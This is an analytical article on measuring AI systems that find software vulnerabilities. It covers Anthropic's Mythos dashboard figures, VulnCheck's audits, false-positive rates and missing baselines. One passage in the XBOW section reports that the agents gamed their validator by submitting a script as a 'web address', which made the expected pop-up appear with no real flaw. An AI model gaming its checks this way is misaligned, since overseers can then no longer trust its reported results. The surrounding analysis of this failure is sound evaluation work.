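Cisco, another early user of such models, wrote that the models' claims were wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". According to Axios, Cisco got better results by making the models state claims in a checkable form than by telling them to be careful. XBOW had built its validators on the same idea. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained why just asking a model whether a flaw is real works badly.

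Because vulnerabilities are rare, even an accurate AI can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 places in a program is vulnerable, and that an AI correctly judges 99% of vulnerable places and 99% of sound ones. Out of a million places, it would flag 99 of the 100 vulnerable ones and 9,999 sound ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right.

XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks the evidence with ordinary software that contains no AI. The check depends on the type of flaw:

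- For flaws that expose secrets, XBOW hides a long random string where an outsider should never be able to read it, such as a server's file system or another user's private profile. An agent that comes back with the string must have reached it.
- For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens the address in an automated browser and looks for the agent's message popping up on the right site.
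- For SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a website's database, the agent supplies one request that makes the database pause for a second and another that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies.

"Zero false positives" best fits the first method, which uses hidden strings, because an agent can hardly guess a random string. But XBOW can't hide strings on a stranger's live website, and Dolan-Gavitt said some of the checks it uses there have somewhat more false positives. De Moor's range of 0 to 10% better describes the checks as a whole. The agents also learned to exploit weaknesses in the checks. In one case, the validator accepted a "web address" that was actually a script, so the pop-up message it was checking for appeared without any flaw in the website. Even finding a hidden string doesn't show that the access was unintended, since some home storage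 devices are designed to let their users read every file.

A validator could avoid all false positives by rejecting every finding. Stricter checks also reject more real flaws, as Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged with the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read a server's files. XBOW can accept as proof a request that returns one standard file, which lets more false claims through, or require a program that fetches any file on demand, which rejects more real flaws. Some types of flaw are hard to validate automatically, including those that let one user reach another's data. These made up the largest group in Shinobi's list of findings in 2026, so a vendor that reported only what a validator could prove might miss much of what its rivals now find.

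Validation also does not measure how often the agents failed. XBOW ran them on software packages from Docker Hub, a public library, attacking each package 100 times for each type of flaw it tested. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. With that many attempts, even agents that nearly always failed could have found many real flaws.

Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by precision because no one knows how many flaws the systems miss in real software. Misses can be counted when the flaws are planted. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the finalists in DARPA's challenge found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier.

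## Counting vulnerabilities: candidates, confirmed bugs, CVEs and patches

AI developers usually advertise the number of vulnerabilities their systems find rather than the share, because they can't count the ones their systems miss in ordinary software. That number depends heavily on what they count. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have announced 37,966 findings in open-source software, 6,009 that outside experts had judged real, 629 that maintainers had patched, or 230 CVEs. It published all four figures on a public dashboard, which few vendors would do. Both Anthropic and its critics have sometimes drawn conclusions that the figures don't support.

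### From "thousands" to 37,966

The earliest and vaguest figure came on April 7, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic had identified "thousands" of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the few it described. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the researchers withheld the details of the rest. The need to withhold details doesn't explain why they left out an exact count, which Anthropic first gave in May.

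The dashboard opened on May 22, and the table compares its totals from that day with those from November 2. An advisory is a public notice about a flaw. It may have a CVE identifier, an identifier from the code-hosting site GitHub, or both.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8% of candidates) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
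| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (7% of candidates) | 5,087 (13%) |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 (71% of reports) | 3,225 (63%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12%) |
| Advisory identifiers | 88 patched flaws had one | 230 CVEs and 503 from GitHub |

Between the two dates Anthropic added 14,947 candidates and 3,491 reports, or more than four candidates for every report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the gap to a shortage of people to validate the findings. That is plausible, and it also means the number of candidates depends on how much computing the company uses for scanning, so a vendor could raise the number by scanning more code.

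The word "disclosed" can also mislead. According to the dashboard, Anthropic has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities", which sounds as if the public could look them up. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out on a security mailing list in May that Anthropic used the word to mean "reported to maintainers".

Most of those reports had no outside review. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every report before it went out, and promised to announce any change to the process in advance. In May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,129 findings as sent directly to maintainers "at their request". By November the label no longer included that phrase, and Anthropic gave maintainers' requests as only one of its reasons for skipping the validation. The company did announce part of the change. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings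 to projects that sign up for them, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. But the dashboard's totals don't separate maintainers who asked for raw findings from those who received them without asking.

Anthropic's largest claim, which does not appear on the dashboard, comes from its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update credited the program's roughly 50 partners with finding more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. That is about 200 each, which fits the company's statement that most partners had found hundreds. However, the update did not list each partner's total or say who rated the severity. Severity ratings matter to the count, since in the update's one detailed example, only 400 of the 2,000 bugs Cloudflare found were high or critical. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German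 article, noted that the dashboard omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The dashboard therefore understates the program's findings by an amount outsiders can't measure.

### What 198 reviews could show

Carlini and colleagues supported the word "thousands" with 198 reports that human contractors had checked. The contractors' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical-severity vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

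Critics focused on the small number of reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put the 198 reviews in its headline, and jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, called the extrapolation "flimsy". The sample's size matters less than how Anthropic chose it. With a random sample of 198, the margin of error on the 89% would be about four percentage points either way, but Carlini and colleagues explained that they sent the most severe bugs to the human reviewers. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, and the researchers did not say how many of the 198 reports were false positives.

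"Within one level" is also a loose standard. There are four levels (low, medium, high and critical), so a model that rated every bug "high" would be within one level of the reviewers on everything except the bugs they rated low. jericho, who has long experience with vulnerability databases, also objected that Anthropic had named no scoring system. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. According to jericho, the same flaw can score 5.0 (medium) under version 2 and 9.8 (critical) under version 3.

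Anthropic's own figures from May show less agreement on severity than the 89%. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. Reviewers therefore rated 69% of the real flaws high or critical. They can't have agreed with the model's exact rating more often than that, because every exact match would also be high or critical.

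By November the dashboard again showed 88% exact agreement, now over 1,868 findings. That table covers only reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high flaws, so a bug that reviewers had marked down was less likely to be listed. This probably explains much of the improvement since May. However, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, or 56%.

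Maintainers disagreed with Claude far more than the firms did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for VulnCheck, compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a similar comparison by Echo, a software supply chain security vendor, of the 27 CVEs among May's 88 advisories.

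| Who checked Claude's ratings | Claude rated high or critical | The checkers rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, 1,868 findings on the ledger | 77% | 76% |
| Maintainers, in VulnCheck's September audit | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers, 27 CVEs | 85% | 63% |

In Echo's sample, Mythos had rated eight flaws critical, and one of those ratings held up. The most striking downgrade was of a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates jobs across many machines. Mythos rated it critical and described an attacker taking control of other customers' workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic explains such gaps by saying that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have access to when it assigns a rating. This is a fair defense of the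 model, but a weaker defense of announcing thousands of severe vulnerabilities based mainly on its ratings.

Others sometimes disagree with maintainers' severity ratings. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that its maintainers rated low but the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored 9.1, which is critical. Maintainers know how people use their software, but the 51.3% still reflects their judgment rather than measured harm. It also covers only flaws that a maintainer had rated.

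### The projection of nearly 3,900

In the May update, Anthropic used the reviewed findings to estimate how many severe vulnerabilities Mythos had already found in open-source code. It multiplied the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical by 62.4%, the share of reviewed findings that had passed review, which gives 3,873, or "nearly 3,900". The company stated that the projection applied "at our current post-triage true-positive rates".

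Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 candidates they examined. The projected total assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate. If they were half as likely to be confirmed, the total would be about 2,500, and if they were a quarter as likely, about 1,800.

Echo argued that the sample was unlikely to be random, and the May figures support this. Candidates that Mythos had rated high or critical made up 27% of all candidates but about 92% of those that people reviewed. Reviewers had therefore looked at only around 150 of the other 16,817, or less than 1%. The dashboard's 90.8% true positive rate is almost no evidence about those milder candidates, so multiplying it by all 23,019 candidates would not give a reliable count of real bugs. Anthropic's projection avoids this mistake because it extrapolates only from severe candidates to other severe candidates.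 It could still be biased if Anthropic sent reviewers the critical candidates, or those with the clearest evidence, first.

If Anthropic had sent its best candidates for review first, the later ones should have done worse. Between May and November, the outside firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) real, a higher share than in the first batch. This is only a partial test, because the November totals include findings from newer Claude models and the later batch may not have contained many of the 4,450 candidates left over from May. But it counts against the suspicion that the unreviewed candidates were mostly junk.

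The figure of 3,900 severe flaws is harder to verify, because the May candidates had most often fallen short on severity. In November's comparison of ratings, outside firms had rated 1,411 findings high or critical, which is a minimum because the comparison leaves out confirmed findings that aren't on the ledger. The claim of "thousands of real vulnerabilities" now has good support, but "thousands of severe vulnerabilities in open-source software" is still a reasonable estimate that nobody has confirmed flaw by flaw.

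### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the affected code. Anthropic says it includes them because it relies on the security firms to tell it which bugs are real. It learns whether a maintainer plans to fix a bug only after sending the report, and the answer may take months.

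This definition is sensible for checking whether Claude reports bugs that don't exist, which it evidently seldom does, at least among the candidates that reach reviewers. It is less suitable for measuring how much useful new information the program produces. The two rates can differ widely. XBOW's, for example, was 72% with duplicates and 49% without them. Anthropic does not publish how many of its 6,009 confirmed findings are duplicates or "won't fix" bugs, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate that excludes them.

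The rate also depends on who judges the findings. The six firms work for Anthropic, which acknowledges that they may sometimes have misjudged a finding in either direction. A maintainer may accept that a bug is real but deny that it is a vulnerability, as curl's team did with most of the findings Anthropic sent it in November.

The 94.2% rate also doesn't describe the reports maintainers receive, because only 1,862 of the 5,087 came through the outside review. No rate has been published for the other 3,225. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had passed on after their review. Some of these must be duplicates that don't need to be reported again. Others are real flaws that haven't been reported yet, because Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

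### What the hash ledger proves

Anthropic uses hash commitments so that it can show later that it already knew about a flaw while the details were under embargo. On November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a hash from SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns a document of any length into 512 bits. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a hash to the document, or to write a second document with the same hash. The process has five steps:

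1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format. The document includes the project, the location of the bug, the time of discovery, Claude's severity rating and instructions for reproducing the problem.
2. It computes the hash of the document and publishes it, without the document.
3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date to the entry.
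4. When the embargo ends, it names the project and releases the document.
5. Anyone can run SHA-3-512 on the document and compare the result with the hash that Anthropic published earlier.

If the document matches the hash, Anthropic had written exactly that document by the time the hash appeared. If Claude rated a flaw "medium" and criminals then used it to break into hospitals, Anthropic couldn't change the rating to "critical", because the altered document would no longer match the hash.

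A matching hash does not prove that the flaw is real, that it is serious or that an AI found it. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Readers can judge the document only after its release. The dates on the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or listed. To prove that a hash was public by a certain date, an outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger saved by someone other than Anthropic.

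The ledger is even weaker evidence about failures. It has no entry for a scan that found nothing, or for a false positive that reviewers rejected before anyone planned to report it. It also leaves out roughly 30,000 of the candidates. In general, a company could commit only to its best findings, or commit to two contradictory documents ("this program is vulnerable" and "this program is safe") and later release the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rule that hashes are never removed from the ledger makes the second trick harder, because the unopened commitments would accumulate publicly.

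To support a success rate with hashes, a developer would have to commit to the full list of targets and the number of runs before starting, then release every result, including the failures. Outsiders would still have to trust that there had been no unlisted runs.

### VulnCheck's audits

VulnCheck has checked Anthropic's numbers more persistently than anyone else. It sells vulnerability data, so it gains when customers distrust raw counts. Its researcher Patrick Garrity began on April 15 by searching the CVE database for "Anthropic". The search returned 75 records, but 35 were for flaws in software such as Anthropic's own Claude Code. Of the 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers or partners, VulnCheck could tie only one to Project Glasswing by name, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found and exploited.

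Garrity counted one CVE, compared with the "thousands" claimed, eight days after the launch. Almost all the findings were still under embargo, and Garrity noted this in the post. The count showed how little the public could verify in April, but it wasn't evidence that the other findings didn't exist.

By June the embargo was a weaker excuse for withholding details. Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline with no details published, and that another 168 would pass it within a month. Anthropic's policy allowed extensions, so it may not have broken its own rules. But Garrity reported in September that Anthropic had only just updated the ledger for the first time since opening it. In June the ledger also omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the program's best-known success, though the flaw now appears in the dashboard's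 list of CVEs.

At the time of the September audit, the ledger had 2,736 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Garrity wrote that having more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones made him question the true positive rate, which was then 91.4%.

The inference is weak, because an entry can be withdrawn even when the finding was correct. Anthropic's glossary defines a withdrawn entry as a commitment that is no longer active. The finding may have been wrong or a duplicate of a known issue, or someone may have edited the entry. Any edit, even correcting a typo, changes the hash, so Anthropic has to withdraw the old entry and add a new one. Duplicates of known issues don't lower the true positive rate, because Anthropic counts them as true positives.

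The ledger had 419 withdrawn entries in November. In the worst case, all of them were false positives that outside firms had wrongly confirmed. The firms would then have confirmed 5,590 real findings out of 6,376, or 87.7% instead of 94.2%. Comparing withdrawals with fixes exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic can withdraw an entry in a moment, while a fix depends on a busy maintainer. The ledger doesn't give the reason for a withdrawal if the finding is still under embargo, but Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many withdrawals were retractions and how many were edits.

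VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 9, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, bringing total fixes to 217. Poireault (2026) repeated the total in Infosecurity Magazine under the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

The 217 is the number of ledger entries marked as fixed. The dashboard's total of patched vulnerabilities on the same day was 629, up from 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers had shipped 208 more patches, not 15. The gap most likely exists because Anthropic waits after a patch before revealing the details, but counts the patch in its totals in the meantime. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. That may have contributed, since Anthropic doesn't explain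 how the two numbers relate. KIberblick, which compared the November audit with the dashboard, concluded that part of the criticism is correct and part rests on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support.

The strongest criticism is that Anthropic counted some bugs more than once. Claude sometimes found the same bug repeatedly, and Anthropic gave it more than one ledger entry. The number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,654 in November. Anthropic said that many findings it had already reported repeated its other findings. When it stopped counting them, three of its totals fell, including the number of reports to maintainers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, but maintainers had presumably already spent time on the duplicates.

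VulnCheck put duplicates at 4.4% of all findings, which may be too low. Duplicates made up 22.5% of the ledger, and most of the 37,966 candidates have never been on it. If the other candidates include duplicates at the same rate, the number of distinct bugs is well below 37,966.

The same VulnCheck audit counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, almost twice the 230 on the company's dashboard. VulnCheck counts any CVE that credits Anthropic, while the dashboard covers only findings from Anthropic's own open-source program. According to VulnCheck, attackers had used two of the 442. One would hope for a low number when the finder warns the maintainer first, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws would have been if attackers had found them first.

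### Why so few patches

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic had already given three reasons in its May update. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. And many maintainers had more reports than they could handle, so a few had asked the company to slow down.

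The first reason is weaker now, because all 1,596 reports sent by May 22 were more than five months old by November 2. Even if all 629 known patches were for bugs in that group, most of the 1,596 would still have had no known patch, although some have since turned out to be duplicates. The second and third reasons still apply, and so does a fourth, that "won't fix" bugs never get a patch.

The same update said that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only bugs that have been patched. With 75 patches for 530 reports, it left out the slow cases, which were the majority. On the dashboard, Anthropic advises treating patches as a more reliable sign of impact than true positives, but a lagging one.

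Patches for open-source software lag partly because the maintainers may be volunteers working in the evenings, while a company can order its staff to fix its own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, nearly 30 times the number of open-source patches. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because "security issue" is a broader term than "vulnerability". Still, the contrast suggests that patch counts depend as much on the maintainers' capacity as on the quality of the findings.

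*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day embargo for flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027. The company aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or once a patch is out. Outsiders will be able to check findings sooner, but overloaded maintainers will have less time to fix flaws before attackers can read about them.

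### Mozilla's 271 bugs and AISLE's 12 CVEs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has paid engineers, and its results look quite different. In April it announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. All 271 had patches by the time the public heard of them. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

The official advisory seemed to contradict the figure of 271. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* noted that the advisory listed only 41 CVEs. The copy that Mozilla (2026) now publishes lists 43, and only three of those credit Anthropic's researchers. A reader might conclude that Mozilla had inflated the number by a factor of about six, or even ninety if only those three count.

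Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained why the count of 271 bugs differs from the number of CVEs. Mozilla gives each bug from an outside reporter its own CVE, but groups the bugs its own staff find under shared ones. Firefox 150 had three shared CVEs, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These 316 bugs include the 271, plus others that Mozilla found in other ways. The three CVEs that credit Anthropic are for different bugs, which its researchers had reported separately a couple of months earlier.

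So the 271 bugs produced at most three CVEs, with Mozilla employees listed as the reporters. Measuring Mythos by searching CVE credits for "Anthropic", as VulnCheck did in April, would have missed all of them. Some other browser makers don't assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves, so the same work there would have produced no CVEs.

Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A "high" rating means that normal browsing could trigger the bug and that the crash looks like one an attacker might exploit. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to check. It also noted that one such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because attackers have to get past further layers of protection. The total of 271 is a solid count of flaws worth fixing, but it doesn't show how many of them would let an attacker break into a computer.

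In January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE. A system from the security company AISLE had found all 12. OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed this, so the claim is better supported than most. OpenSSL also used AISLE's suggested fixes for five of them. One of the 12 was rated high severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE listed these ratings in its post but not in the headline, *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities*.

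If OpenSSL had grouped the bugs as Mozilla does, AISLE might have had a single CVE to advertise. AISLE also found six bugs that received no CVE because OpenSSL fixed them before release. A CVE count omits these bugs, although catching a flaw before it ships is arguably better than finding it afterward.

The denominator in "12 out of 12" includes only the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in that release, so the system's recall is unknown. In April OpenSSL patched seven more, including one that AISLE had reported on January 6. AISLE found five of the seven, all of which OpenSSL rated low. Neither of AISLE's posts gives the number of reports that OpenSSL rejected, so the system's precision is unknown as well.

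AISLE's share of the flaws in a release also depends on who else is searching. Other teams independently reported three of its five April flaws. Anthropic was one of those teams. Its report came 63 days after AISLE's and concerned the flaw that OpenSSL and the National Vulnerability Database rated so differently. Fort presented the gap between the reports as evidence that AISLE's purpose-built system had beaten the most capable model in the world. AISLE did report the flaw first, but the dates don't show when Anthropic started looking.

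## Missing baselines: compared with which model, tool or person

Fort's comparison of AISLE with Anthropic was incomplete because nobody knows how long either system had searched OpenSSL. Many announcements include no comparison at all. Finding 50 flaws with a vendor's system is newsworthy if last year's model, a free scanner and an experienced tester would each have found five, but not if each would have found 60.

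Four baselines are common, and they answer different questions:

- An older model shows whether AI has improved.
- An existing tool shows whether a buyer needs AI at all.
- A skilled person shows whether the system could do an expert's job, if both get the same time and access.
- Earlier discoveries show whether a claimed "first" really came first.

How good a system looks depends on what it is compared with. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) described a test in which an AI system found five flaws in a collection of targets. That result might have looked good on its own, but a conventional scanner from the company ULTRARED found nearly 100 in the same collection. Hackaday pointed out that the blog post about the test was also an advertisement for the scanner.

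### Mythos against older models

Anthropic did publish a baseline for Mythos Preview, using its own earlier models. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of five levels. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos produced 595, more than twice as many. The gap was far wider at the top level, complete control of the program, which Mythos reached ten times and Opus never reached.

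Benchmarks led by university researchers later showed a similar gap. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to write an exploit for each of 898 known flaws, with some of the usual defenses switched off. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran both trials itself.

An older model looks much better when an expert directs it. Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* describes how a researcher at the security company spent a few days searching the FreeBSD kernel with Opus 4.6, found real flaws, and then wrote two working exploits over a weekend. Praetorian sells its own automated flaw finder. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that another company had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw that became Mythos's best-known find. That company had to guide the model, whereas Anthropic said it hadn't guided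 Mythos.

Anthropic's April comparison also left out its rivals' models. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a close competitor. Readers of the April announcement could see that Mythos was a big step for Anthropic, but not how far ahead of rival models it was.

### AISLE's test of isolated functions

The best-known challenge to Mythos concerned finding flaws, where its lead over older models was smaller. Within two days of the announcement, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Fort, reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis behind Anthropic's showcase examples. Fort gave the models the function that contained each flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked each model once to assess it. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

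All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The flawed function copies up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96, a classic mistake. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The code deletes a record if a number in the incoming packet is low, and adds a record after the existing ones if the same number is high. These numbers wrap around like a car's odometer, so an attacker can choose one about two billion away from the expected value that counts as both low and high. The code then tries to attach the new record to one it has just deleted, and the machine crashes. Fort graded the eight models' answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model, gave an answer that covered the whole sequence. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, classed the OpenBSD code as robust.

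Fort acknowledged that giving the models isolated functions removes most of the search, and that some prompts contained hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw. Fort therefore called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited AISLE's result without mentioning that the models were given isolated functions.

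Fort also reported no Mythos baseline for the same prompts, so readers cannot tell how far behind it the small models were. In another of Fort's tests, several small models correctly judged a harmless code snippet that resembles a vulnerability, while many larger models did not. But Fort first ran that test in May 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 passed it.

### Patched code and the base rate

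A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of AISLE's models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a "very fair test" and ran six models three times each on both versions.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Raised a false alarm on the patched code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
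| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

FreeBSD stores the length as a type of number that can't be negative. Most of the false alarms were based on the mistaken idea that an attacker could get past the new check by sending a negative length.

A model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the original code, so perfect detection means little without the second column. The false alarms matter even more in a real program, where, as Dolan-Gavitt pointed out, flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 10 of which contain a flaw, and a model detects every flaw but also raises false alarms on two-thirds of the sound functions:

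- Real alarms: 10
- False alarms: 99,990 × 2/3 = 66,660
- Total: 66,670, of which 0.015% are real

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to find the ten flaws. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about 110 alarms, and the same person could check them in less than three days.

The two-thirds rate may be too high for ordinary code. A patched function is almost identical to a vulnerable one, with the same risky copying and untrusted input, and only a short check makes it safe. Most functions don't resemble vulnerable code this closely, and even a poor model should rarely flag one that formats a date. But a function that relies on a safety check elsewhere in the program can look vulnerable when a model is given only that function. Eighteen runs on a single function can't establish the rate across 100,000 functions.

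### Semgrep's whole files

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much the choice of function had helped. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the flawed function, with eight runs of each. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was in the right function and explained a substantial part of the flaw. A substantial part means at least two of the three elements Semgrep looked for in the OpenBSD flaw, and part of the mechanism in the FreeBSD one.

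| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and 54 of 80 on single functions, so most of their success depended on being pointed to the function. In another 18 of the whole-file runs, a model mentioned the right function but reported a different bug first. Semgrep's scoring was partly mechanical, and one of DeepSeek's six successes on the OpenBSD function included every required element but concluded that the code was safe.

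Semgrep wrote that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", but in its own tests GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two runs where it was given the whole file and no hint beyond the choice of file. It did miss some details that Semgrep required for a full score.

Semgrep said its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's scaffold also let Mythos run the program, use a debugger and check whether suspected flaws were real. Mythos also had many more chances. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. They didn't say how many runs examined the file containing the flaw, or how many of those missed it. Mythos might find the flaw every time it examines the file or one time in fifty, so even if the other models' detection rates had been measured perfectly,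 there would have been no Mythos rate to compare them with.

### From one file to a whole kernel

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but found it in all three runs by a third vendor, Vidoc Security, reported in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. In Vidoc's setup, a person chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and each chunk went to a separate agent that could also read the rest of the code. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of its runs and the OpenBSD flaw in none. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's examples from the video library FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL.

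The contrast suggests that a simple scaffold can overcome much of the difficulty of a long file. But Vidoc's agents covered the FreeBSD file in 42 chunks, and Vidoc did not report how many false alarms came from the 41 without the known flaw. Vidoc also did not try to write exploits.

AISLE's follow-up no longer preselected the file. Fort's *System Over Model* described a scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short security briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings skeptically over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code.

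Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models had also been in the patched-code test, so their results show what the scanner's extra steps changed. They had found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs on the isolated function, and with the scanner they found it in 6 of 9 on the whole file. Their false alarms on the patched version fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9. The scanner lowered recall and raised precision, although Fort's count seems to cover only false alarms about this flaw, not others in the file.

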